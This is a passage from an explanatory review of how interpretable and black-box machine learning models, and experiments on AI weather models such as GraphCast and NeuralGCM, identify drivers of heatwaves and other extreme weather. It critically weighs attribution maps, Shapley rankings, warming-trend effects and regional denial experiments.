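Subtracting the linear model's contributions from the network's shows where the two models differ. The network gives more weight to the high over France and less to the Icelandic low. Off Portugal, the difference changes sign from day to day. A correlation of 0.84 leaves about 30% of the variation in the network's maps unaccounted for. This remainder should include whatever the network learned beyond the linear model, but it also includes any errors in the attribution method, which were considerable for convolutional networks in the tests with circles and squares. The researchers found no consistent pattern in the remainder that would explain the network's extra skill.

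They also searched for the network's optimal input, the map that produces the hottest forecast. An unrestricted search gave noisy maps and absurd temperatures, so they required each map to have about the same overall size and roughness as real weather. They started the search from every day in the test data and averaged the results. The forecasts for these maps still averaged 11.5 °C above normal for two weeks, far beyond anything in the simulation.

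The average optimal input again resembled the linear model's weights. The researchers explain this by writing the network's forecast as

network forecast = linear forecast + correction

The gradient of the linear part is the map of weights M, which is the same for every input, so it pushes every search in the same direction. The gradient of the correction depends on the starting day and tends to cancel out in the average. An optimal input can therefore look like a linear model's map even if the network also uses nonlinear patterns.

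Only about a sixth of the 11.5 °C came from the correction, so the linear model would also forecast extreme heat for these maps. The temperature is implausible mainly because the maps are unrealistic. Their overall strength is realistic, but nearly all of their highs and lows favour heat in France, whereas on real days some of the pattern is always missing or reversed.

The researchers searched for maps that raised the network's forecast without changing the linear model's. The maps they found showed a strong high over the Norwegian Sea and a contrast in soil moisture between northeastern and southwestern France. They varied greatly with the starting day, so they are weak evidence of a new precursor.

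### Fixed filters and a linear layer

The scattering network offers a clearer explanation of the extra skill, because most of its calculation is fixed in advance. It works in four steps:

1. Slide a small wave-shaped filter, called a wavelet, over the Z500 map. There are 24 of these filters, with three sizes and eight orientations.
2. Take the absolute value of the result, so that only the strength of the response remains.
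3. Average this strength over areas about eight grid points across, or roughly 800 km at the latitude of France.
4. Multiply these averages by learned weights and add them up, together with a coarse version of the Z500 map and the soil moisture values.

The absolute value in the second step allows the network to use small waves that a linear model can't. Suppose that four neighbouring points have height anomalies of +20, −20, +20 and −20 m. A linear model with weights of +1, −1, +1 and −1 would add 80 to its forecast. But if the wave moved by one grid point, the same weights would subtract 80. If the crests can be anywhere, these effects cancel out over many days, and the linear model learns to ignore the wave. The scattering network computes a strength of about 20 m in both cases, so it can learn that small waves in a certain region tend to come before heat, wherever the crests are.

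To check where the extra skill came from, Lovo, Lancelin and colleagues removed the 24 filters and kept only the coarse Z500 map and the soil moisture. The skill dropped from 0.310 to 0.286, the same as the linear model's, even though the coarse map had 1/64 as many values as the original. So linear forecasts need only the broad pattern of highs and lows, and the improvement comes from finer detail. This experiment is more convincing than an attribution map because it measures how removing the filters affects forecasts of weather the network hasn't seen.

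The researchers also calculated how much each type of information contributed to the forecasts. They multiplied the size of each weight by how much its input typically varies, and added up the results.

| Information | Share of importance |
|---|---|
| Coarse Z500 map | 51.0% |
| Soil moisture | 13.5% |
| Oscillations of about 400 km | 20.0% |
| Oscillations of about 200 km | 10.4% |
| Oscillations of about 100 km | 5.2% |

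About 65% of the importance therefore belongs to information that the linear model also uses, and 35% to the finer oscillations. However, adding the oscillations accounts for only about 8% of the network's skill. The figures differ because importance counts every contribution at full size, even when contributions cancel out or repeat what the coarse map already provides. Treating the 35% as a share of the predictability would greatly overestimate the role of the oscillations.

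The network's weights also show where the oscillations matter and in which direction. The forecast is hotter when heights over the North Atlantic rise and fall from north to south, and cooler when they do so from east to west. Oscillations in any direction lower the forecast if they are over France and raise it if they are over Iceland. Attribution maps of the convolutional network pointed to many of the same places but couldn't separate the oscillations by scale and orientation.

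### What the oscillations might be

No one has yet explained physically why these oscillations come before heat in France, but their orientation gives a clue. The wind roughly follows lines of equal height, so heights that alternate from north to south imply bands of stronger and weaker westerly wind, while heights that alternate from east to west imply winds that turn repeatedly north and south. The network may therefore be distinguishing a strong, narrow jet over the Atlantic from a more disturbed one.

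It may not be detecting waves, because a wavelet also responds to a single sharp change in height, such as the edge of a jet or a small, intense low. The inputs are daily averages, and a 400 km wave travelling at 10 m/s would cover more than 800 km in a day, so it would largely disappear from the average. If the features are real waves, they probably move slowly. Otherwise they may be part of the shape of larger weather systems.

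The network uses the oscillations, and they improve forecasts of unseen weather in one climate model, so they are precursors of heatwaves in that model. The abstract of *Tackling the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-off in a Hierarchy of Machine Learning Models* calls them new drivers of heatwaves, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Finding out whether they help cause the heat would require experiments on the atmosphere of a climate model, which the researchers propose as a next step.

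The study's design also limits what its models could find. It excludes any influence from unusual ocean conditions, and it starts each forecast on the first of the 14 days, when the high is often already in place. Each day counts as a separate heatwave if the two weeks that follow are hot enough, so one long hot spell supplies many examples, most of them from after it began. All four models therefore learn more about how heat continues than about how it starts. The researchers saw no obvious difference in the convolutional network's maps for the onset of heatwaves, but a network trained mainly on continuing heat may not have learned what is special about onset. The linear model might also compare less well with the networks at longer lead times, which the study didn't test.

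### Should researchers replace black boxes?

The results bear on an influential 2019 article by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, which urged people who make high-stakes decisions to use models they can understand directly instead of explaining black boxes. Lovo, Lancelin and colleagues draw on several of Rudin's arguments: a black box can make the right forecast for the wrong reason, an importance map shows where a model found useful information but not how the model used it, and complex models often outperform simple ones by less than people assume.

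The heatwave results support this argument. The scattering network is as accurate as the convolutional one, and its own weights serve as the explanation, so no separate explanation method can introduce errors. However, someone has to choose filters that suit the problem, and interpretable models are generally harder to build and train.

Other climate researchers have also built interpretability into their models. Lovo, Lancelin and colleagues cite a 2022 network by Barnes and colleagues, designed for image tasks in which location matters, as evidence that interpretable designs can lose very little accuracy. They also cite regression models that forecast extreme heat in the United States up to four weeks ahead better than physics-based models. *Interpretable probabilistic forecast of extreme heat waves* (Lovo, Herbert and Bouchet, 2023) presented the index network as a way to see which combination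 of Z500 and soil moisture matters, though with slightly less accuracy than a deep network. The index network can use several weighted sums instead of one, which didn't improve the heatwave forecasts but might help with the Madden-Julian Oscillation, a large area of cloud and rain that moves eastward through the tropics.

Reading a model's weights doesn't settle what they mean physically. The linear model and the index network are equally accurate, but the linear model gives relatively more weight to soil moisture, so their weights can't both measure how much dry soil contributes to real heatwaves. Mascolo and colleagues interpret the pattern of the linear model's weights over the Atlantic as evidence of almost stationary Rossby waves, but Lovo, Lancelin and colleagues conclude that such a map can't distinguish these waves from the effects of smaller travelling weather systems.

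They also caution that their results may not apply to other extremes. Two-week temperatures over France respond almost linearly to the inputs, partly because averaging over a large area and a long period smooths out local detail. They accept that black boxes could have a greater advantage on more strongly nonlinear problems. Blocking may be one of these, but we can't tell from Zhang and colleagues' comparison of their network with a simpler model.

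## Which drivers do networks trained on observed extremes point to?

Training on observed extremes avoids the errors of climate models, but the observations cover only about 40 to 75 summers, and the climate warmed over that period. Most of the drivers these networks point to are familiar, such as high pressure, dry soil and unusual sea temperatures. Their ranking by importance depends on the lead time, the explanation method and the input variables.

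### Heat on the same day or the next

Buschow, Keller and Wahl (2023), in *Explaining heatwaves with machine learning*, measured how well nine weather variables explain European heatwaves on the same day. They used ERA5 summers from 1950 to 2020 and condensed the daily heatwave maps into ten regional indices. They compared models for all 512 subsets of the variables and used Shapley's rule to divide the explained variance among the variables. A variable gets credit only if it improves the results for years left out of training. This tests whether the variable contains information about heatwaves, while an ordinary SHAP map shows only that one trained network uses it.

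Z500 received about 28% of the credit and moisture in the top soil layer about 15%. Buschow and colleagues warn against concluding that the upper-level circulation causes 28% of heatwaves. Even the direction of causation is unclear with same-day data, because hot air raises the 500 hPa level and hot days dry the soil.

One of Buschow and colleagues' results probably reflects an effect of the heat. The heights of the 500 and 1000 hPa levels usually rise and fall together, yet each was more useful when the network also had the other. They suggest that this is because strong heating creates a shallow low near the ground, beneath the high. This pairing of a low beneath a high distinguishes a heatwave from an ordinary passing high.

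The network explained 70% of the variance and a linear regression 43%, a much wider gap than for two-week heat over France. Part of the gap comes from the choice of target, because the indices stay almost flat between heatwaves and then jump, which a linear model can't reproduce. Ranking the variables by Shapley's rule gave nearly the same order for both models. Ranking the linear model's variables by coefficient size instead put soil moisture first and Z500 third.

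In *Quantifying atmospheric and land drivers of hot temperature extremes*, Garcia Mesa, Palma and colleagues (2026) forecast extreme heat one day ahead at six sites. A day counted as extreme if its maximum temperature was in the top 10% of 1950–2000 values for that time of year. The inputs were maps of pressure and geopotential, local soil moisture at three depths over the previous week, and the summer's average carbon dioxide concentration. They trained 20 networks per site on data up to 2013 and calculated SHAP values for 2014–2024. The table lists the sites from south to north. The last column comes from a second set of networks, which used observed temperatures and a drought index in place of soil moisture.

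| Site | Circulation | Soil moisture | Carbon dioxide | Land share with drought index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marrakech | 83.5% | 0.2% | 16.3% | not tested |
| Córdoba | 73.3% | 9.4% | 17.3% | 7.2% |
| Belgrade | 68.3% | 16.4% | 15.3% | 11.0% |
| Lyon | 66.2% | 15.4% | 18.3% | 20.9% |
| Hannover | 85.6% | 10.8% | 3.5% | 11.2% |
| Stockholm | 71.9% | 19.7% | 8.4% | 14.7% |

Garcia Mesa and colleagues describe this as a northward increase in the importance of soil moisture. Its importance is distinctly low in Marrakech, probably because the soil there is dry every summer and so varies too little to help a forecast. But the increase isn't steady farther north. Hannover has a smaller share than Lyon or Belgrade, and with the drought index, Lyon has a larger share than Stockholm.

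In the half of the forecasts where the networks were most confident, they correctly identified at least 99% of the extreme days at every site. At Stockholm, though, 108 of the 253 confident forecasts of extreme heat were false alarms, compared with 37 of 253 at Córdoba. The study's benchmark, always forecasting the more common outcome, is easy to beat one day ahead. A better benchmark would forecast an extreme day tomorrow if today is extreme.

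### Heat several weeks ahead

In *Global extreme heat forecasting using neural weather models*, Lopez-Gomez, McGovern and colleagues (2022) trained networks on ERA5 to forecast temperature anomalies worldwide, 1 to 28 days ahead. The best network, ExtNet, was trained with a score that heavily penalises errors on extremes. On extremely hot summer days over land, its errors were smaller at every lead time than those of a persistence forecast, which assumes that today's anomaly will last. Beyond two weeks, they were also smaller than those of ECMWF's control forecast. However, ExtNet was no better than ECMWF at identifying the hottest 5% of days, because its forecasts became smoother with lead time.

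Integrated gradients attributed the most importance to the temperature anomaly already present. Soil moisture below 7 cm became more important as lead time increased, while moisture in the top 7 cm hardly mattered at any lead time. This makes physical sense because deeper soil dries and recovers more slowly. Outgoing infrared radiation, which shows where there are high clouds and tropical storms, was also important at all lead times. But these results are averaged over the world's land, so they don't show whether tropical storms influenced forecasts for Europe.

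Van Straaten, Whan and colleagues (2022), in *Using Explainable Machine Learning Forecasts to Discover Subseasonal Drivers*, studied western and central Europe in ERA5 data for 1981–2019. Their model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. It is not a neural network, but explaining it raises the same problems. The model forecast whether the average temperature over a week, two weeks or a month would exceed a threshold. They measured each input's importance with SHAP values and by shuffling the input in time to see how much the forecasts got worse.

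For weekly temperatures predicted less than five days ahead, the height of the 300 hPa level was the leading driver. At longer lead times, sea surface temperature, snow cover and deep soil moisture became the leading drivers, as expected, since they change slowly.

Missing inputs explain some of the differences between the studies.

| Study | Lead time | Leading drivers | Not among the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
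| Buschow and colleagues | Same day | Z500, top soil layer | Temperature, ocean |
| Garcia Mesa and colleagues | 1 day | Mostly Z500, then soil moisture or carbon dioxide | Temperature, ocean |
| Lopez-Gomez and colleagues | 1–28 days | Present temperature anomaly, with deeper soil gaining | Sea surface temperature, snow |
| Van Straaten and colleagues | 1–31 days | 300 hPa height at short range, then ocean, snow and deep soil | Near-surface air temperature |

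High pressure and dry soil appear in all four studies, but only van Straaten and colleagues could have found that sea surface temperature matters most several weeks ahead. The temperature anomaly in Lopez-Gomez and colleagues' study may also be a proxy for dry soil or a warm ocean, as temperature was for dry soil in the French heatwave experiments.

*Skillful Subseasonal-to-Seasonal Forecasting of Extreme Events with a Multi-Sphere Coupled Probabilistic Model* (2025) also links a heatwave to dry soil in China's Sichuan Basin. It explains temperature forecasts for the fourth week ahead using Grad-CAM, which is closely related to the XGrad-CAM method used for the blocking maps. However, the map explains only the ensemble's most accurate member, which may have done well partly by chance.

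### When the warming trend looks like skill

Hot days have become more common, so a model can improve its forecasts just by recognising that a summer is recent. Suppose a heat threshold is exceeded 20% of the time in the first half of a record and 60% in the second half. The Brier score measures the average squared error of probability forecasts:

BS = average of (outcome − forecast probability)²

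The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Always forecasting the overall average of 40% gives a score of 0.24. Forecasting 20% in the first half and 60% in the second gives 0.20, an improvement of 17% without any information about the weather.

Van Straaten and colleagues therefore split their forecast into two parts:

p = p_trend(t) + g(weather)

The first part depends only on the date and follows the rising frequency of heat. The random forest supplies the second part, and the researchers measured its skill against the trend alone:

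skill = 1 − BS(p) / BS(p_trend)

The full model had skill at many lead times compared with a fixed average, but its skill at 15 to 31 days was close to zero compared with the trend. The main exception was its 15-day-ahead forecast of whether a month would be warmer than the median. More detailed checks suggested that the model also added useful information about hotter months at this lead time. But the study covers nine targets at eight lead times, and the best of 72 results can look good by chance.

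This weakens the ranking of drivers at long range. The ranking shows which inputs the random forest used, but there is little evidence that those inputs improved most of these forecasts. Even the most important inputs changed the forecast probability by only about 5 percentage points on average.

At first, the researchers removed the trend from the temperatures before defining the hot periods. This treated moderate heat in the 1980s and stronger heat in the 2010s as the same kind of event, and the forecasts did badly in the last decade of the record.

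Garcia Mesa and colleagues instead included carbon dioxide as an input so that the network could use it to represent the trend. Carbon dioxide accounted for more than 15% of the SHAP total at four of the six sites. For a heatwave at Córdoba in August 2021, it was generally the second most important input, which they describe as a clear human contribution.

The network can't establish this. Carbon dioxide had a single value for each summer and rose every year, so the calendar year would probably have served almost as well as an input. The reference days for the SHAP values came from 1950–2013, when the concentration was always lower than in any test summer. The network therefore had to extrapolate, and carbon dioxide could receive a large share on any test day.

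This input also doesn't fully separate warming from weather. Warming raises Z500, which the study measures against its 1950–2000 average, so part of the warming trend may be attributed to circulation. Buschow and colleagues found direct evidence that a trend can enter through other inputs in this way. Their network had no date or carbon dioxide input but still reproduced much of the regional rise in heatwaves, mainly through evaporation and moisture in the second soil layer. These two variables added comparatively little to the network's overall performance.

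Researchers can also use networks to study the trend itself. Davenport and Diffenbaugh (2021), in *Using Machine Learning to Analyze Physical Causes of Climate Change*, trained a network to recognise days of extreme rain in the US Midwest from maps of sea level pressure and Z500. The maps contain no direct information about moisture, so the network had to sort the days by their circulation. The researchers could then check whether the patterns linked to extreme rain had become more common or now brought more rain.

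Davenport and Diffenbaugh found no significant change in the frequency of the patterns over four decades, but more rain fell when they occurred. The increase coincided with stronger moisture flow from the Gulf of Mexico on those days, according to Meteorological Technology International's *Stanford researchers predict extreme precipitation with machine learning*. Because the network received no moisture data, this is separate evidence for a familiar mechanism, in which warmer air can hold more water vapour.

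### Many days, few events

Daily data make a short record look longer than it is. Van Straaten and colleagues calculated a 31-day average for every day, so neighbouring averages shared 30 days. Their 39 summers contain only about 100 separate monthly periods, fewer than the roughly 300 candidate inputs. Lopez-Gomez and colleagues tested their networks on more than 34,000 cases of extreme heat, but these came from only five years, and one heatwave can produce hundreds of cases by covering many grid cells for many days.

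Several remedies address this:

- **Keep whole years together.** Buschow and colleagues assigned complete years to either training or testing, so that a network couldn't train on the first half of a heatwave and be tested on the second.
- **Resample in blocks.** To estimate the uncertainty of a skill score, researchers often draw random cases from the test data and recalculate the score many times. Lopez-Gomez and colleagues drew whole years, and van Straaten and colleagues drew blocks of up to 60 days. Drawing single days would have made the results look too certain.
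- **Repeat the explanation with different years.** Van Straaten and colleagues trained on five selections of summers and mapped only the grid points that were significant in at least four. The important areas of snow cover moved considerably from one selection to another. Retraining on the same years with new starting weights, as Garcia Mesa and colleagues did, can't reveal this problem.
- **Leave poor models unexplained.** Garcia Mesa and colleagues also trained networks on the hottest 5% of days, which left 278 to 378 extreme days per site for training. The forecasts were so unstable that the researchers disregarded the SHAP values.

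Pre-training on simulations, which helped with ERA5 blocks, is another option. *Can Transfer Learning be Used to Identify Tropical State-Dependent Bias* (2024) uses it to study how tropical rainfall affects the circulation over the North Pacific weeks later. It builds on work by Mayer and Barnes, who used explainable networks to find conditions in which forecasts at this range are more reliable than usual. The study adds artificial errors to the simulated data and measures how many samples a network needs during retraining before its explanations reveal those errors.

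### New candidates for drivers

The random forest pointed to some less familiar drivers. One was the air temperature about 1.5 km up, from the tropical Atlantic into the western Sahara. Van Straaten and colleagues suspect a link to tropical disturbances but call any explanation speculative without a causal analysis. Snow cover ranked above sea ice, the reverse of what an earlier study had suggested.

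Sea surface temperature made the largest positive contributions to forecasts for two hot periods in the summer of 2015. But van Straaten and colleagues cite work by Wehrli and colleagues that found it to be of low importance for the second period, which began in mid-July. The ocean pattern may have been a useful sign of heat in other years without contributing much to this event.

*XAI4Extremes* (Wei, Bora and colleagues, 2025) proposes another new driver, this one for heatwaves in Indochina between February and May. The network received maps of 23 variables for the seven days before a possible heatwave. The importance that integrated gradients assigned to temperature at 200 hPa, about 11 to 12 km up, grew in recent decades. The paper suggests that warm air at this height suppresses rising air and cloud, so more sunshine reaches the ground.

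This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for the trend is thin. The researchers required at least a week between heatwaves to keep the events separate, which left about 120 from 1959 to 2022. The maps include only the heatwaves that the network forecast correctly. Judging by the reported detection rates, there were between 9 and 16 of these in each of the five periods compared, and the network missed 20 of 31 heatwaves in 1972–1984.

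The upper air also warmed over these decades. If the reference input stayed the same, the warming could have moved the 200 hPa temperature further from the reference and increased its contribution, even if the effect of that temperature on heatwaves hadn't changed. Wei and colleagues point out that temperature near the ground also rose without becoming more important to the network, so warming doesn't necessarily increase a variable's contribution. But a network can rely on one of several warming variables and ignore the others. Repeating the analysis with a separate reference for each period would help show whether the role of the upper air has changed.

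## What do experiments on the inputs of global AI weather models show?

Researchers can change the starting state of an AI weather model's forecast and run it again, an experiment they can't do on the real weather. Each run takes minutes or less, so they can do many. They can calculate gradients, which show how small changes anywhere in the starting state would alter a chosen feature of the forecast. They can also run denial experiments, in which they erase the unusual weather from one region, or from everywhere else, and see how much of the event the model still forecasts.

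### Tracing a storm's winds back 36 hours

Getting gradients from a physics-based forecast requires an adjoint model, a separate program that carries sensitivities backwards in time. Adjoint models are laborious to write, and they rely on a linearised version of the forecast model that is usually valid for only a few days. The software used to train an AI weather model can calculate the gradients automatically.

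Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, compared the two approaches on Xynthia, a cyclone that killed more than 50 people in western Europe in February 2010. In 2014, Doyle and colleagues had used the adjoint of a physics-based model, COAMPS, to find what the storm's winds depended on. Baño-Medina and colleagues asked the same question of an AI model called SFNO. Their target was the average kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay:

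K = ½ × average of (u² + v²)

Here u and v are the eastward and northward winds. SFNO moves forward six hours at a time, so a 36-hour forecast takes six steps. The gradient is a product with one factor for each step:

∂K/∂X₀ = ∂K/∂X₆ × ∂X₆/∂X₅ × … × ∂X₁/∂X₀

X₀ is the starting state and X₆ is the state 36 hours later. Each factor measures how one state responds to small changes in the state before it.

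The two models were sensitive to nearly the same features. Both sets of maps highlighted a narrow filament of moist air inside an atmospheric river, stretching from west of the Azores towards Portugal. More moisture in the filament and less on either side would have strengthened the winds. For the north-south wind, both models' maps showed an S-shaped pattern off Portugal. SFNO's maps were blurrier, although its grid was finer. Baño-Medina and colleagues compared the maps by eye because the models differ in their starting data, variables and grids.

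They also tested the gradients by changing the starting state. The changes were no larger than typical errors in the starting data, about 1 °C and 1 m/s at most. Adding them raised the kinetic energy by up to 70 m²/s², in a storm that reached a little over 200 m²/s², and subtracting them lowered it by about as much. Moving the same changes 20° west hardly affected the forecast.

This is good evidence that SFNO had learned a realistic link between moisture and wind, but weaker evidence about why Xynthia formed, because a feature can be essential to a storm even if its gradient is small.

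Some of the gradients were less realistic. SFNO's winds near the ground responded to conditions high in the atmosphere, and Baño-Medina and colleagues know of no physical reason for this. The model also relied so heavily on geopotential height that this partly masked the influence of other variables. The same happened for two typhoons. As with neighbouring grid points, a network can use one of several closely linked variables in place of the others, so a large gradient for height doesn't show that height, rather than temperature or wind, matters physically.

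Baño-Medina and colleagues expect gradients from AI models to work at longer lead times than adjoints because the AI gradients don't assume linearity. But a single gradient from any model describes only small changes around one forecast. The practical advantage of an AI model is its speed, which lets researchers recalculate the gradient for hundreds of slightly different starting states.

### Finding a better start for the 2021 heatwave forecast

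Vonich and Hakim (2024), in *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis*, used this repeated procedure on GraphCast. Forecasts of the heatwave were accurate up to about a week ahead, and they wanted to know whether a slightly different starting state would have given a good forecast earlier. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the forecast from the ERA5 starting state x.
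2. Calculate its error L by comparing it with the weather that followed.
3. Change the starting state slightly in the direction that reduces the error: x_new = x − η ∂L/∂x, where η sets the size of the change.
4. Repeat, and gradually lengthen the forecast.

The last step matters because gradients become very irregular over long forecasts. A later version of the method starts with a two-day forecast and extends it by three days at a time.

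The new starting state reduced the error of the ten-day forecast over the Pacific Northwest by more than 90%, and longer optimisations improved forecasts somewhat up to about 23 days ahead. Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the procedure uses the weather that followed. The result shows only that GraphCast can produce the heatwave from a state close to the observed one.

Vonich and Hakim also started Pangu-Weather from the state they had found with GraphCast, and its forecast improved by a similar amount. They inferred that the changes mainly corrected errors in ERA5, not errors in GraphCast. This matters for reading the changes as a physical explanation, because the optimisation can also compensate for a model's own errors. For example, if a region's heat anomaly triples from 2 °C to 6 °C but a model multiplies it by only 2.5, the optimisation will raise the starting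 anomaly to 2.4 °C. The forecast is then right, but the extra 0.4 °C was never in the atmosphere. Starting a second model from the same state would reveal the mistake if that model multiplies by 3, because it would forecast 7.2 °C, but not if it also multiplies by 2.5, because it would forecast 6 °C again.

A larger study by the same researchers weakened their inference. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, optimised 732 forecasts, two for each day of 2020. All of them improved, and the average squared error at ten days fell by 86%, which is a fall of about 63% in the typical size of an error. In a subset of 61 forecasts optimised over a longer period, some skill remained up to 33 days ahead. But when Pangu-Weather started from the optimised states, its error fell by at most 21%, at four days, compared with 62% for GraphCast at the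 same point. Vonich and Hakim now conclude that the changes correct both ERA5 and GraphCast.

On average, the 732 changes cool the air over the subtropical cloud decks, warm and moisten the air near the equatorial rain belt, and strengthen the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Random errors in ERA5 would mostly have cancelled out over so many dates, so this pattern is more likely to correct a lasting bias, in GraphCast or in ERA5, than to reveal what caused particular weather events.

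The result for the 2021 heatwave also proved less robust than it first seemed. In *On the robustness of AI model forecast skill and initial condition uncertainty*, Miyawaki, Fei and colleagues (2025) ran eight AI models from Vonich and Hakim's starting state, and the accuracy of the forecasts varied widely. One of the eight was NeuralGCM, a hybrid from Google that solves the equations of large-scale air flow and uses a neural network for processes such as cloud formation. They ran NeuralGCM 1,000 times with varied starting states, and more than one of these states led to an accurate long-range forecast. They suggest that such states may work because errors in the states cancel out the model's own errors. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) tries to separate the two kinds of error by using Pangu-Weather as an independent check on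 changes to the starting state optimised in GraphCast.

The same technique can search for a worse event instead of a better forecast. Whittaker and Di Luca (2026), in *Constructing extreme heatwave storylines with differentiable climate models*, used NeuralGCM to look for small changes to the input that would have made the 2021 heatwave hotter, with a penalty on large changes. The resulting heatwave was up to 3.7 °C hotter than the hottest of 75 ordinary runs, with a stronger block and larger Rossby waves. The search did not explicitly aim for a stronger block, so this result supports the usual view that blocking intensified the heat. However, a search for the hottest outcome can exploit a model's errors, as the search for optimal inputs did when it produced two-week forecasts of 11.5 °C above normal for France.

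### Erasing the weather region by region

In *Revealing the Mechanisms of Heat Extremes Using an AI Enabled Diagnostic Framework*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran denial experiments on the August 2022 heatwave in South China. This was the region's longest and most intense August heatwave since at least 1961, and 360 million people experienced temperatures above 40 °C. At 950 hPa, roughly 500 m up, the air was 2.6 °C warmer than normal on 2 August and about 5 °C warmer by 13 August.

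The researchers first checked that NeuralGCM could forecast the event, since a model that misses a heatwave can't help to explain it. In a forecast started on 2 August, daily temperatures over South China stayed within 1 °C of ERA5 for the first ten days. The forecast map of temperature anomalies for 2–13 August had a correlation of 0.91 with the observed map and a typical error of 1.25 °C.

They then divided the world north of 30°S into 24 boxes, each spanning 60° of longitude and 30° of latitude. They replaced the starting conditions in the air and at the sea surface with normal August values in one box at a time, and reran the forecast for each box. The table shows how much cooler the forecast for South China became when they removed the anomalies in the most influential boxes.

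| Erased anomalies | Forecast period | Cooling over South China |
|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring boxes | 2–7 August | 0.35 and 0.40 °C |
| Northwest Pacific | 2–7 August | 0.43 °C |
| Europe, two boxes | 8–13 August | 1.16 and 1.94 °C |
| North America, three boxes | 8–13 August | 1.47, 1.61 and 1.09 °C |

Xiang and colleagues describe a relay in which nearby conditions mattered most for the first five days, Europe from about day 5 to day 8, and North America from about day 8 to day 11. Without the anomalies in one of the European boxes, South China cooled sharply after 7 August but began to warm again on the 10th. North America's effect grew after then.

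The order partly reflects distance, because the researchers erased every anomaly on the same day, 2 August. The experiment shows how long each region's influence took to arrive. It doesn't show that Europe became active in one week and North America in the next. Conditions over Europe that day may have depended on earlier weather over North America.

Xiang and colleagues also used the reruns to trace how the influence travelled. They subtracted the forecasts without European or North American anomalies from the full forecast, which revealed a wave train that carried energy eastward across the continents and strengthened the high over East Asia. Over South China, the air sank more, became drier and held less cloud, which would let in more sunshine. The result comes closer to a mechanism than an attribution map can, because it includes the steps between the distant anomaly and the heat.

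The effects of the five distant boxes in the table add up to 7.27 °C, more than the whole anomaly of about 5 °C, so they are not shares of the heatwave. An effect that needs several regions together counts in full for each of them, as with gradient times input in the two-point example. In the South China case, several regions probably helped to maintain one wave train, so erasing any of them disrupted it.

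To test the regions together, Xiang and colleagues kept the starting anomalies in nine boxes (the eight in the table and one more next to South China) and set the rest of the world to normal. The nine boxes cover about 25% of the globe. The heatwave appeared in almost the same place, though somewhat weaker and smaller. Its temperature map had a correlation of 0.74 and a typical error of 1.63 °C relative to NeuralGCM's own full forecast, not the observed heatwave. When they instead kept the anomalies everywhere except in the nine boxes, the model failed to reproduce the heatwave's strength or pattern.

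This comparison favours the nine boxes because they include all the areas around South China, where the heat was already developing on 2 August. A stricter test would keep the four nearby boxes in both runs and compare the five distant boxes with five others. That would show how much of the reconstruction depends on Europe and North America.

Each experiment was also a single forecast, and Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that without an ensemble, the effect sizes may be biased and the ranking of the regions may change. Their significance test treats the days as independent, although temperatures on consecutive days are closely related. However, erasing most of the other distant boxes had almost no effect, so the large effects are unlikely to be just the chaotic growth of any change to the starting state.

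### Causes in a model and causes in the atmosphere

A denial experiment can establish a cause within the model. The researchers changed only the weather over Europe between two NeuralGCM runs, so that change caused the cooler forecast for South China. An attribution map is weaker evidence because it divides up one forecast without testing what the model would have done in other weather. PreventionWeb's *AI framework pinpoints global drivers of extreme heatwaves* similarly contrasts regional experiments with gradients, which describe only how the model responds to small changes in its inputs.

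In the June 2026 heatwave, the trough west of Iberia may have accompanied the high over Europe without contributing to it or to the heat. Researchers could test this by weakening the trough in a model's starting state and rerunning the forecast. If the high and the heat stayed the same, the trough was probably not an important cause of either in that model.

Researchers can draw conclusions about the atmosphere only if the model also responds to the change as the atmosphere would. A good forecast of the real event doesn't guarantee this. Xiang and colleagues repeated their experiments in FuXi and got similar results. This makes an error peculiar to NeuralGCM less likely, especially because FuXi, unlike NeuralGCM, is purely data-driven. But both models were trained on ERA5, so they could share some errors.

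Repeating the experiments in a conventional physics-based model would provide stronger evidence and seems computationally feasible. Xiang and colleagues' main experiment needed only 24 regional forecasts, although PreventionWeb's article says that such studies have traditionally needed thousands of computationally intensive simulations. Miyawaki and colleagues cite a study of the 2021 heatwave that used 250 runs of ECMWF's physics-based model. AI models could search for influential regions with little computing, and a physics-based model could then check the few that matter.

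Li, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of tropical forecast errors on two extreme precipitation events*, made a comparison of this kind for two periods of extreme rain and snow in western North America in the winter of 2022–23. They used Pangu-Weather, NeuralGCM and the UFS, a physics-based model from the US weather agency NOAA. Instead of erasing the weather in a region, they repeatedly nudged the tropics towards what had really happened:

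corrected state = forecast state + λ × (observed state − forecast state)

With λ = 0 the forecast runs freely, and with λ = 1 the observed weather replaces it. Nudging the tropics improved forecasts three to four weeks ahead in all three models, most in the UFS, which started with the least skill. It also improved the simulated processes by which tropical weather sets off Rossby waves. The agreement with a physics-based model makes it more credible that the tropics really influence these events.

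Nudging also avoids some of the unrealistic weather that erasing creates. Li and colleagues reduced λ gradually towards the edge of the tropics to prevent abrupt jumps. In Xiang and colleagues' experiments, a box of average August weather sits next to the real weather of 2 August. The atmosphere is never average over such a large area, and a sudden change in height at the edge of the box implies a strong wind that the starting state doesn't contain. The model may partly be adjusting to this mismatch. Xiang and colleagues found similar influential regions when they divided the map differently, which suggests that the edges didn't produce the main result. But the new division also revealed a strong influence from the Tibetan Plateau, which the original boxes had obscured.

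The problem is worse in further experiments, in which Xiang and colleagues erased only the temperature and moisture anomalies or only the wind and height anomalies in a box. They concluded that the Northwest Pacific acted mainly through wind and height, and one of the neighbouring boxes mainly through temperature and moisture. But a state with the 500 hPa height of a warm column of air and the temperature of a normal one is physically inconsistent, so these results are less reliable than those from erasing all the anomalies together.

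A denial experiment can also test only influences that the model represents. NeuralGCM has no fully interacting land surface, so Xiang and colleagues could not test the effect of dry soil, even though a drought accompanied the heatwave. Their "local" influences are conditions in the air and at the sea surface. Whittaker and Di Luca cite a study with 100 simulations of the 2021 heatwave in which differences in soil moisture alone changed the peak temperature by about 3 °C. The absence of soil from the list of drivers in South China is therefore not evidence that soil was unimportant there.

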